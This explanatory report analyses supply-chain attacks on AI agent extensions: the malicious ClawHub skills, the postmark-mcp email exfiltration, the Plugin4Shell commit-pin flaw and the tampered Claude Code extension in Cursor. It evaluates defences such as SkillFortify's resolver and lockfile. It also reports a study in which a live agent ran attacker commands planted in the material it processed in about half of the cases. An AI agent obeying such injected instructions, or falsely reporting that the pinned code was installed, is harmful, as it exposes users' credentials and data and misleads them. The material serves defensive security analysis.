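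The 335 skills had professional-looking documentation and plausible purposes, such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Each listed another program to install as a prerequisite, and that program was the malware. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the macOS version as Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version could record what the user typed.

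A prerequisite is a dependency that a skill's author states in prose. The people who wrote these skills chose both the supposed dependency and where to download it, and no resolver was involved. With signature checks on, the malicious mirror in the 2008 study could add only genuine packages, whereas the ClawHub skills could send people to any program.

Legitimate skills also have prerequisites, and the Agent Skills format has a field where authors may describe them, so the instruction alone was not suspicious. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov carried out the audit with an OpenClaw bot, which narrates the firm's report and remarks that when a skill calls for a prerequisite, "you do it".

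Imitated names played a small part in the campaign. Koi counted 29 skills whose names resembled that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, compared with 111 aimed at cryptocurrency users and 57 for YouTube. A check for misspelled names would have missed most of the malicious skills, because people chose them for what they promised to do.

The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two performed the market searches they advertised but also gave the attacker control of the machine. One, presented as a weather tool, sent the bot's configuration file to an outsider. The other three asked users to install a fake authentication program.

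### What the different counts include

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had raised its count of malicious ones to 824. The Chinese security firm Antiy reported 1,184, but it searched ClawHub's historical repository, which also holds skills the marketplace no longer lists. Its count therefore can't be used to calculate the share of listed skills that were malicious on a given day.

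Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of a sample of OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports Koi's result alongside an audit by Snyk, which found that 283 of 3,984 skills exposed passwords or keys to the language model. Snyk counted insecure design, so many of those skills may have honest authors.

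The lowest figure comes from *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an academic study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two community registries. It counted a skill as malicious only after confirming its behaviour.

| Who counted | What they searched | Result | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, early February 2026 | Every skill then on ClawHub (2,857) | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
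| Koi, 16 February 2026 | ClawHub after it had grown to over 10,700 skills | 824 malicious | about 7.7% |
| Antiy | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 malicious | not comparable |
| Bitdefender | Skills from the first weeks | Malicious skills | about 17% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | 283 exposing passwords or keys | 7.1% |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 skills in two registries | 157 with confirmed malicious behaviour | 0.16% |

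Koi's first percentage is about 75 times that of the academic study, mostly because one attacker uploaded the same thing hundreds of times. Excluding the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. A single actor was also behind 54.1% of the cases in the academic study, and excluding that actor lowers the study's malicious share to about 0.07%. The remaining difference is small enough that the choice of registry or the standard of proof could explain it, particularly since Koi's remaining figure is based on only six skills.

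A user's chance of installing something harmful depends on how often people download each skill, so none of these percentages measures it. A campaign that fills a marketplace with near-copies may still attract few users.

### Extensions that change after people trust them

Postmark, a company that sends email for other companies' software, published the source code of an MCP server that lets agents send email through its service, but did not publish the server on npm. Someone unconnected with Postmark copied the code and put it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, also sent a copy of every email to an address outside the user's control.

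Anyone who reviewed an earlier version would have found ordinary working code, but that review would not have covered the later versions people went on to use. An email server also suits this kind of theft because it normally sends messages to outside addresses. The agent would have correctly reported that the email had gone out.

The package came from the wrong publisher from the beginning and later included text that nobody had reviewed, but neither problem caused an error. Checking the publisher with Postmark would have exposed the package before it did any harm. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have prevented the copying but left users running a stranger's server.

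In August 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of the security firm Zenity, reported a similar problem with cloned skills whose content changed after people had come to trust them. A new clone is hard to judge because its text can match a reputable skill's. Once a user approves the clone, that approval also covers any later changes.

In the axios compromise of 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the library's main maintainer and published two malicious versions of the real package, not an impostor. Both versions added a dependency that axios did not need, and installing it gave the attacker remote access to the machine. npm removed both versions after about three hours.

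This is close to what Cappos and colleagues called an extraneous dependency, but a check of the metadata would have found nothing wrong, because the false requirement was in the metadata of a release from the maintainer's own account. npm's resolver correctly installed what that release required. Users whose lockfile had an older version, and who did not update it in those three hours, kept the clean copy. An agent following a skill that installs axios without specifying a version does not have this protection.

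### What a commit pin promises

Agent plugins usually come from Git repositories, and the usual defence against later changes is to pin the plugin to one commit, a saved state of the project. Git calculates a 40-character identifier for each commit from the files and their history, so different files produce a different identifier. A marketplace can review a plugin at one commit and put the identifier in its index. The pin is meant to ensure that users get the files the reviewer saw, whatever the repository's owner does afterwards.

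*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security firm AIR on 17 September 2026, explains why the industry relies on pinning. In a June test, a malicious skill that AIR planted in a marketplace reached more than 26,000 agents. AIR also took over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which affected 134,000 agents. Pinning should protect users after such a takeover, but AIR researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman found that it didn't in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot or Google's Gemini CLI.

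The agents asked Git for the pinned commit but did not check which commit they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would install it and report that it had installed the pinned version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent checks which commit is on disk after fetching the plugin and stops unless it matches the pin.

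The repaired agents verify what they download, as pip does when it checks a file's hash. Before the repair, they used the pin only to locate the download.

Sakis (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A plugin that had been harmless for months could therefore change without the user doing anything, even if the marketplace's index was correct and its reviewer had read the right files.

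To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control the plugin's repository, for example as a dishonest author, as a new owner or through a stolen account. The attack on three of the agents also failed for plugins hosted on GitHub, which does not allow the repository setup the attack required. Plugins on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server, which the agents also officially support, had no such protection. The flaw in Gemini CLI took a slightly different form, which GitHub's restriction does not prevent. According to AIR, a marketplace can't solve the problem by itself because the agent interprets the pin.

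| Agent | Fix | What the vendor made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June 2026 | Release notes that do not mention the flaw |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | A line in the list of changes about verifying plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by early October | A statement that GitHub blocks the necessary kind of repository |
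| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program and directs users to its successor |

The researchers had found the flaw in May and reported it to all four vendors in June. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), no vendor had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That is bad for administrators who read release notes to decide which updates are urgent. The notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes, including fixes for dropped connections and changes to plugin loading speed. Digital Matters also found that GitHub's own reference for Copilot's command-line tool described pinned plugins as unaffected by changes to a repository's branches.

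AIR has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a vetted marketplace for agent extensions, but Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the substance of its claims by changing their programs. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* lists the flaw among those that researchers consider an immediate risk to businesses. Sakis said that nobody had reported a real attack by 21 September, but expected somebody to try one because the method was public.

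### The false Claude Code extension in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, runs a marketplace where its users can install extensions written for Microsoft's editor, VS Code. On 29 October 2026, this marketplace delivered a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. The English notice lists version 2.1.313, and a Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists version 2.1.312.

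The extension collected details about the computer and its user, added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and tried to set up a lasting remote connection. Mistakes in the malicious code caused the last step to fail unless the user had started Cursor with administrator rights, which is rare. Cursor still advised affected users to change their passwords and keys, and warned that removing the extension might leave other parts of the malware running.

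Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported that an attacker had published the extension to the marketplace, which would point to a weak check on who may publish as Anthropic. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* instead traced the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and that was exposed there. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker then found another credential in Cursor's internal data and used it to place the copies directly on the marketplace's cache, the store of files from which users download.

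This did not require Anthropic's publisher account, so stricter checks on uploads would not have helped. Like a mirror in the 2008 study, the cache delivered files made by others and could substitute different ones. Fedora's metalinks and package signatures guard against this. An editor could also have detected a substitution by checking a signature made by Anthropic, as long as the accepted key did not come from the cache.

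Cursor removed the extension, shut down the entire marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service before reopening it. It found no other altered extensions. It also persuaded the company hosting the attacker's server to take it offline, which cut off the remote connection for machines still running the malware.

### Which cases are dependency confusion

Most of the marketplace cases are not dependency confusion in the strict sense, because they did not involve a choice between two sources offering the same package name. People who installed axios on 31 March requested the right package from the right registry, and people who installed a ClawHub skill received the skill they had selected.

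The closest match is a fault in OpenClaw itself, which attracted much less attention. OpenClaw comes with plugins for connecting to messaging channels, and a workspace, the folder in which the assistant works, can also contain plugins. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43571*, when versions before 2026.4.10 looked up a channel's plugin during setup, they preferred a workspace plugin that shadowed the bundled one. A malicious workspace could thus get its own plugin loaded without passing the intended trust check.

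The OpenClaw fault also makes it hard to accept AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in agent software. OpenClaw's developers had fixed a plugin vulnerability that has its own catalogue entry, and `postmark-mcp` had already shown in 2025 that attackers could exploit the way agent tools are distributed.

Users rely on a name leading to the expected publisher, on a version's content staying the same, and on the agent using the text that somebody reviewed. The following table sorts the cases by which of these failed.

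| Case | Connection that failed | Dependency confusion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub campaign | Name to publisher: strangers supplied the skills and the supposed prerequisites | No. Users chose the malicious skill themselves |
| `postmark-mcp` | Name to publisher, then reviewed text to text used | Not strictly. Nobody had to choose between two indexes, but the real owner had left the name free on npm |
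| Clones reported by Zenity Labs | Reviewed text to text used | No |
| axios | Reviewed text to text used: a new release came from a stolen account | No. The package and registry were genuine |
| Plugin4Shell | Version to content | No. The agent contacted the intended repository |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor | Name to publisher: Anthropic had not made the copy | No. The one configured source had been altered |
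| OpenClaw's plugin lookup | Name to publisher: the workspace took precedence | Yes, with a local folder in place of a public registry |

The usual remedy for dependency confusion is a rule that ties each name to one source. That rule alone would have prevented only the last of these cases. It could also have prevented `postmark-mcp` if someone had tied that name to Postmark's own repository, but a user who knew to do that would probably not have installed the npm package.

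A marketplace skill can also introduce a bad dependency after it is installed. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* considers skills that teach Claude Code how to manage a project's packages. Such a skill can influence which packages the agent installs, as the list of indexes in pip's settings file does for pip. A company could configure its private index correctly and still lose control of which packages are installed if the agent followed the skill's instructions instead.

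### Scanning and publisher checks

ClawHub responded to Koi's findings by partnering with VirusTotal, a service that tests files with many antivirus programs. Koi offered its own checker, an OpenClaw skill called Clawdex, which compares a skill with the firm's database of known malicious ones before installation and can also check skills already installed. By 16 February the malicious skills on ClawHub included fake security scanners, so users looking for a scanner there had to work out which one to trust.

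Koi considered manual review hopeless once a marketplace had more than 2,000 skills, and ClawHub nearly quadrupled in size in about two weeks. Scanning scales better, but a database of known cases misses those nobody has found yet, and a broader search for suspicious instructions can also match legitimate ones.

Removal works reasonably well on the marketplace itself. After researchers confirmed and disclosed 157 malicious skills, 93.6% of them were gone within 30 days. Removal there does not delete copies elsewhere, such as those that Jia and colleagues found months after Koi's report.

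Publisher verification addresses impersonation. Requiring proof of a connection to Postmark would have kept `postmark-mcp` from using the company's name, or at least shown that its author was someone else. Verification would do little against most of the ClawHub skills, which did not pretend to come from a well-known publisher. A verified author can also become dishonest or sell a popular skill to a dishonest buyer.

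Verification also fails when the attacker controls the real publisher's account, as with axios. Axios's maintainers normally released new versions through npm's trusted publishing, with a signed record of the build. The malicious versions had no such record, but npm installed them anyway because it does not require one. An installer could refuse any release that lacks a record when earlier releases had one, although this would also block an honest maintainer who had to publish by hand in an emergency.

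Kapner writes that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source code. A verified-publisher label is quicker to check, and may make them less inclined to read the code. A developer who relied on the label in Cursor's marketplace on 29 October would have seen Anthropic's name on a copy that Anthropic had not made.

### Waiting periods

An installer can refuse new versions until they are a few days old. pnpm, an alternative to the npm client, added such a setting in September 2025, npm followed in early 2026, and pip now has one too. The delay is meant to give security firms time to find many of the malicious releases before they can be installed.

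The length of each incident roughly shows how much it would help to delay installing new releases. The malicious axios versions were available for about three hours, so even a one-day delay would have protected everyone who applied it. `torchtriton` was on PyPI for about five days. The malicious version of `postmark-mcp` went unreported for about a week, which is longer than many people would be willing to wait.

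The delay also holds back security fixes. An administrator who waited seven days for every release would have run a version of Claude Code with the pin flaw for seven more days in June, and there was no reason in the release notes to make an exception. Some installers let users exempt specific packages, which helps when they know a fix is urgent.

Waiting before installing a new release works poorly for skills. Most skills give no version, so an installer often has no release whose age it could measure. It could use the date of the last change in the Git repository, but Git lets the author set that date. An age check could also miss an attack like Plugin4Shell, in which the attacker could change the code without changing the version that the marketplace had pinned. In the Cursor case, an age check would have helped only if the editor got the release date from somewhere other than the compromised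 marketplace.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits the damage even if nobody has identified the extension as malicious. If a skill's script can read only the project folder and can't use the network, it can't read the user's browser passwords or send them anywhere. This would help in several of the cases, whichever connection had failed. The Codex release after the one that fixed the pin isolated plugins more strictly and made the program deny network access if it couldn't update its security policy.

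Many of the ClawHub instructions were for the user to download a program and run it directly. A program run this way had the user's full rights on the machine, even if the agent was in a sandbox.

Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, because skills are not isolated from the agent's authority. A sandbox that blocks the user's files may not limit the agent's access to email and cloud storage. Removing that access would often defeat the purpose of installing the assistant.

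The `postmark-mcp` server needed network access, permission to send email and the text of each message to do its ordinary work, so a sandbox that allowed those things would also have allowed the theft. To prevent the theft, a user would have needed a rule about who could receive each message, enforced by something other than the server.

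## Proposals for a dependency resolver and lockfile for agent skills

A resolver considers the whole set of extensions that an agent would install, including their dependencies, whereas scanners, publisher checks and sandboxes mostly deal with extensions one at a time. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a resolver for skills as part of SkillFortify, a Python program that also scans skills for malicious content, gives them trust scores and writes a lockfile.

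### Five families of rules

Like libsolv, SkillFortify turns the choice of versions into a SAT problem. The variable x(s,v) is true if version v of skill s is in the installation. The solver also receives a graph of each version's dependencies and conflicts, the permissions Cap(s,v) that each version needs, and the set A of permissions that the user allows. In the table, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

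| Family | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Install at most one version of each skill | ¬x(s,v) ∨ ¬x(s,w), for any two versions v and w |
| C2 | Install an acceptable version of each skill the user requests | x(s,w₁) ∨ x(s,w₂) ∨ …, over all acceptable versions |
| C3 | With each skill, install an acceptable version of every skill q it requires | ¬x(s,v) ∨ x(q,w₁) ∨ x(q,w₂) ∨ … |
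| C4 | Never install two versions that conflict | ¬x(s,v) ∨ ¬x(q,w) |
| C5 | Never install a version that needs a permission the user doesn't allow | ¬x(s,v), whenever Cap(s,v) ⊈ A |

The first four families serve the same purpose as DNF's rules, but C5 has no counterpart in DNF, pip or npm. SkillFortify describes permissions as levels of access (none, read, write or admin) to eight kinds of resource, such as files, the network and the shell.

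Suppose a user allows skills to read and write files but not to use the network, and asks for `invoice-check` 1.0, which requires `page-layout` 2.0 or later. The marketplace has `page-layout` 2.0 and 2.1. Version 2.1 fetches its templates from a website, so C5 adds the rule "not `page-layout` 2.1". C2 puts `invoice-check` in the installation, C3 requires one of the two versions of `page-layout`, and only 2.0 is left. If the marketplace had only 2.1, there would be no solution.

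A C5 rule contains a single statement, so it removes a version outright. Deleting such versions from the graph before solving would produce the same installation. Keeping the rule in the formula mainly improves the error message, because the resolver can report that the obstacle is a permission rather than a missing version.

The set A applies to the whole installation, so a user who allows network access for one skill allows it for all of them, much as yum in 2008 accepted any trusted key for any package. One skill that reads private files and another that sends data out can each satisfy C5, and Bhardwaj leaves the risks of such combinations to future work.

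### What the theorem guarantees

Bhardwaj calls an installation secure if it contains an acceptable version of everything its skills require, none of its skills conflict, and none needs a permission outside A. Mancinelli and colleagues defined the first two conditions for Linux packages, calling them abundance and peace. The soundness theorem states that the rules have a solution exactly when a secure installation exists, and that every solution describes one. Therefore, if the solver finds no solution, no secure installation exists.

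The proof matches each condition to a family of rules. For example, if x(s,v) is true, C3 can hold only if the variable for an acceptable version of each required skill is also true. Conversely, setting the variables for the members of a secure installation to true and all others to false satisfies every rule.

The wording has a small gap, because an empty installation meets all three conditions even when the user has requested a skill that doesn't exist and the rules have no solution. The theorem holds if the definition also requires the installation to include the requested skills and at most one version of each skill, as the proof assumes.

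A second version of the proof, in the appendix, also requires the graph to have no cycles. SkillFortify checks for cycles before it writes any rules and stops with an error if it finds one. The rules don't need this restriction, because if two skills require each other, C3 holds when both are installed. DNF routinely accepts such pairs. Jia and colleagues found that cycles are common among skills with dependencies, so SkillFortify would reject many skills if their authors declared every reference as a requirement.

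### What the solver does not know

The theorem covers only the graph that the solver receives, and few skill authors declare their dependencies. If the text of `invoice-check` includes an instruction to install `glyph-set` from PyPI, but the skill's metadata lists no dependencies, C3 produces no rule and the solver correctly reports that `invoice-check` alone is a secure installation. The agent later installs `glyph-set` without consulting the solver. SkillFortify's lockfile couldn't record `glyph-set` anyway, because it allows only three formats: Claude Code skills, MCP servers and OpenClaw skills.

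A declared dependency can still resolve to the wrong skill. Suppose a stranger publishes a skill named `page-layout`, numbers it 2.2 and states that it needs only file access. If the graph includes it among the genuine versions, all five families of rules accept it, because it is the only version of `page-layout` in the installation, is later than 2.0, conflicts with nothing and states permissions within the limit. Each variable contains only a name and a version, so the solver cannot prefer the genuine publisher. This is the same problem as with `libx`, in a collection where more than half the skills share their name with another.

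C5 stops the false skill only if the graph lists the permissions the skill actually uses. Bhardwaj first defines Cap(s,v) as what a version requires when it runs, but later as what the version declares. If the solver relies on declared permissions, the protection depends on a separate scan that compares them with the skill's contents.

That scan infers permissions from patterns, such as network read access from a web address or shell write access from a shell command. The scan misses commands that a script assembles while running. Bhardwaj also excludes what a model does in response to a skill's instructions, so a skill whose plain-English instructions lead the agent to send a file elsewhere may show no violation. SkillFortify has no sandbox to catch this later, since its runtime enforcement is only a design.

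### How the lockfile checks content

SkillFortify records its choice in a file named `skill-lock.json`. Each skill has an entry with its version, format, permissions, trust score, dependencies, scan result and SHA-256 hash. The installer calculates the hash of the content it receives and compares it with the one in the entry. A mismatch means either the skill or the lockfile has changed.

This is an improvement for skills, because approval of a skill normally carries over to later changes. It would also have exposed the substitution in Plugin4Shell. Like pip's hashes, it doesn't help if the first resolution picked the wrong skill.

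The published format has several weaknesses:

- It has no field for a skill's source. When a hash doesn't match, the user can't learn from the lockfile where to get the right copy.
- It has no field for the allowed permissions, although Bhardwaj's own definition of a lockfile includes them. An auditor can't tell what limit the solver applied.
- It describes the hash as covering the skill file. Unless the program also hashes the rest of the folder, a change to a script would go unnoticed.
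- A hash of all the entries is meant to reveal tampering with the lockfile, but nobody signs it. Anyone who can edit the entries can calculate a new one.

Bhardwaj ran the lockfile command twice on each of ten configurations and got identical files each time. The format requires each file to record when it was generated, which would normally differ between runs, and none of the reasons given for the identical output explains why the times matched.

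A lockfile can also preserve a known vulnerability. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Among skills whose package versions could be determined, 49.6% depended on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. In 78.3% of those, the vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill, so a lockfile written that day would have pinned the vulnerable version. Few of these vulnerabilities are easy to exploit, since an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

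### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested the resolver on artificial graphs of 10 to 1,000 skills, with random requirements and version limits. The median time over five runs on a 12-core Apple workstation was 0.05 milliseconds for 10 skills and 27 milliseconds for 1,000. These times include building the graph and the rules, solving the rules and ordering the skills.

The result shows that resolution is fast enough, as decades of RPM experience would suggest, but gives little indication of how often real skills would have a solution. The graphs must have been free of cycles, because SkillFortify rejects graphs with cycles, and they didn't contain the name collisions that make real skills hard to identify. Testing on real graphs would be difficult until more authors declare their dependencies. The SAT solver is an optional extra that SkillFortify doesn't install by default.

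The scanner's test used 540 program-generated skills, divided equally among the three formats. Half were malicious, each with one of 13 kinds of attack. The scanner flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones, giving it 100% precision, 92.59% recall and an F1 score of 96.15%.

These scores probably overstate how well the scanner works, because the attacks in the test and the scanner's patterns come largely from the same reports of malicious skills and tools. The harmless skills in the test also use only the permissions they declare, whereas real ones often run other programs and contact websites. Bhardwaj calls a collection of real skills "the sterner test". The study also doesn't compare the scanner with others on the same skills.

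The scanner found all 24 skills that gave an attacker remote control of the machine, but only four of the eight that imitated another skill's name. It found none of the eight cases of dependency confusion. Bhardwaj had expected this, because the scanner reads one skill at a time and would need a list of legitimate names and their owners to recognise the attack. The resolver lacks that information too, so neither part of SkillFortify detects dependency confusion.

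Bhardwaj also reports that the scanner's information-flow rule added no detections. The rule looks for data leaving the machine by flagging skills that both encode data and contact an untrusted address. It fired 44 times on the malicious skills, always on one that simple pattern matching had already flagged, so removing it left the total at 250. The test can't show whether the technique is weak or the artificial attacks were too easy to match. The result contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the combined analysis finds attacks that pattern matching misses.

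### The trust score and circular dependencies

SkillFortify rates each skill from 0 to 1 on four signals. By default, who published it and what the scan found each count for 30% of the score, and its use by other people and its record of past flaws for 20% each. The program then adjusts the score for dependencies:

effective score of s = score of s × lowest score among all its direct and transitive dependencies

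Suppose `invoice-check` scores 0.8 and requires `page-layout`, which scores 1.0 and requires nothing. The effective score of `invoice-check` is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8.

Now suppose `page-layout` also requires `invoice-check`. This makes `invoice-check` one of its own transitive dependencies. The lowest score in that set is 0.8, so the effective score becomes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The score drops because the formula counts the weaknesses of `invoice-check` twice, even though its publisher and scan result haven't changed. The drop moves it from SkillFortify's highest trust level, "formally verified", which starts at 0.75, to "community verified", which starts at 0.50.

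Bhardwaj defines the formula only for graphs without cycles, so this isn't an error in the mathematics, but making SkillFortify accept cycles would require changing the score as well as the cycle check. Leaving a skill out of its own dependencies would restore the 0.8, as would giving the whole loop the lowest score of any skill in it. The second option treats the loop as a single item, as rpm does when it sorts packages.

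The level names can mislead even without a loop. A new skill from an anonymous author scores 0 for both its publisher and its use by other people. If the scan finds nothing and SkillFortify counts the absence of past flaws as a clean record, the skill scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which makes it "community verified" before anyone has used it.

Scores also halve about every 69 days without an update, and an update resets the age to zero. This is meant to penalise abandoned skills, but it also favours a release published an hour ago over one that people have used safely for months, whereas installers with waiting periods favour the older release.

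### What installers do now

Several available systems already handle parts of this problem. Claude Code resolves dependencies between plugins. OpenClaw installs the npm packages its plugins need (OpenClaw, *Plugin dependency resolution*). *Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) presents a package manager and marketplace for skills.

| System | Missing dependency | Circular dependency | Same name from another source | Check on content |
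| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillFortify | No solution | Error before solving | Sources not distinguished | SHA-256 hash of each skill |
| Claude Code plugins | Installed if possible; otherwise an error | No published rule | Other marketplaces blocked by default | Git tags, which their owner can move |
| OpenClaw plugins | Plugin fails to load | Left to npm | Left to npm | No npm lockfile in OpenClaw's own plugin packages |
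| Skilldex | Skills have no declared dependencies, only bundles | Doesn't arise | Names unique in the marketplace; a project's copy overrides others | None described |

Claude Code has the strictest rule on sources. According to Anthropic, a marketplace's maintainer can list other marketplaces from which its plugins may take dependencies. Only the list of the marketplace hosting the plugin being installed counts, so a listed marketplace can't add a third one. If a forbidden dependency is declared in the marketplace's index, Claude Code refuses the installation. If it is declared in the plugin's own file, the installation finishes without the dependency and the plugin then fails to load.

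Plugins that a user turns on through a claude.ai account are an exception. For these, Claude Code accepts another claude.ai plugin with the right name, even if the author tied the dependency to a particular marketplace. A substitute that states no version passes any version check. An outsider can't force this substitution, because the user must have turned on the other plugin.

Version ranges in Claude Code restrict a dependency's version number but don't fix its content. They refer to Git tags, so if a maintainer moves a tag to different code, the next installation fetches that code. For npm dependencies, the range doesn't affect which version Claude Code downloads. Claude Code only disables the dependent plugin afterwards if the version is outside the range.

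Anthropic gives no rule for plugins that require each other, and two Claude Code commands seem designed as if no plugins did. Claude Code refuses to disable a plugin that another one needs and suggests a command that disables them in the right order, but no such order exists if they require each other. Another command removes automatically installed dependencies that no installed plugin requires. If two of these required each other, the command would never remove either under the documented rule.

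OpenClaw handles dependencies only when someone installs or updates a plugin. Loading a plugin never starts a package manager, so a missing package causes an error instead of a download. OpenClaw also tells npm not to run packages' installation scripts, which are npm's equivalent of RPM scriptlets. This blocks malicious installation scripts but not malicious code that runs when the plugin loads.

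Skilldex's marketplace stores only each skill's description and GitHub address. The installer downloads whatever is at that address, so an author can change a skill after Skilldex has listed it. Skilldex also scores how well a skill follows Anthropic's format, but Saha and Hemanth stress that the score doesn't measure quality. Skilldex warns users about scores, trust and duplicate names but never blocks an installation over them, because Saha and Hemanth expect strict blocking to drive users to workarounds. It would therefore install the false `page-layout` with at most a warning.

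Lockfiles for agent extensions exist. Vercel's Skills CLI, a widely used installer, has `skills-lock.json`. Jia and colleagues cite a bug report in which an experimental command dropped the subfolder from a skill's recorded source, so the address no longer led to the right place. MCPShield, a security tool for MCP servers, records SHA-512 hashes of server configurations but doesn't resolve dependencies.

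The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires a server's name to start with a reversed web domain or a GitHub account that the publisher has proved it controls. Only Postmark could therefore register a server under Postmark's domain. The rule doesn't protect people who install directly from npm, as the users of `postmark-mcp` did.

### Typed manifests and clusters

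Jia and colleagues recommend that marketplaces require a manifest that separately lists the skills, packages and outside services a skill depends on, with the source and version of each. The manifest would supply the requirements that SkillFortify's C3 needs, and the sources would let a resolver distinguish two skills named `page-layout`. Skill authors could leave out references that only suggest an alternative, such as those in the Windows 95 skill. A program like SkillDepAnalyzer could draft the manifest for the author to correct.

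They also propose a field for dependency clusters, which are groups of skills that refer to each other. An installer would treat each group as one unit and stop if a required skill was missing or incompatible. They base the field on npm's peer dependencies, which let a package declare what it must be installed alongside. npm enforced these only weakly in versions 4 to 6, which led to version conflicts. Version 7 installs them automatically and blocks conflicting combinations.

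A cluster would let a resolver accept dependency loops without imposing an arbitrary order on them. But someone who needs one skill from the group of 140 about Bitcoin might have to take all 140 and accept their permissions, unless authors marked most members as optional. Jia and colleagues allow for optional members, but the resolver's information would then again depend on the author's judgement.

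Jia and colleagues propose a command like `npm audit` that reports known vulnerabilities anywhere in the dependency graph. They also advise authors who reuse a skill to record its exact version, source repository and path.

A manifest wouldn't stop an author from listing malware as a dependency. The ClawHub skills that delivered malware listed it as a prerequisite, and if they had listed it in a manifest, an installer could have installed it automatically. But a manifest would let a marketplace compare each listed source with an approved set before anyone installed the skill.

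### What text leaves undeclared

The main objection to manifests is that a skill works through instructions that a model interprets. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that skills don't specify what must be true before they run, what they change or what they depend on. An instruction to "use whatever charting tool is available" has no single dependency to declare. RPM handles a similar case with provided names, but this works only because packagers agree on a name such as `mail-service` and declare it.

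Evidence from ClawHub supports the objection. Li, Guo and colleagues found that most skills had no dependency file, and only 3,188 had one that their scanner could use. SKILL.md files contained 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky installation instructions as separate installation scripts did. Agent programs don't normally run those scripts automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md whenever it uses the skill.

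They also used a live agent to run 200 skills that their scanners had flagged, after planting an attacker's instructions in material the agent had to process. The agent carried out the planted command in 48.5% of cases, almost always in its own shell before the skill had started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of cases. No manifest could have declared the agent's behaviour, because it came from how the agent built the command, not from anything the skill required.

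Although the objection is right that a manifest will be incomplete, the manifest can still be useful if the agent program enforces it. The program could refuse to install any package that isn't in the manifest, as OpenClaw refuses to install packages while loading a plugin. An omission would then cause an error that the author could fix, instead of a silent download. But an agent with a shell can fetch and run a program without using a package manager, so the rule would need a sandbox that blocks other downloads.
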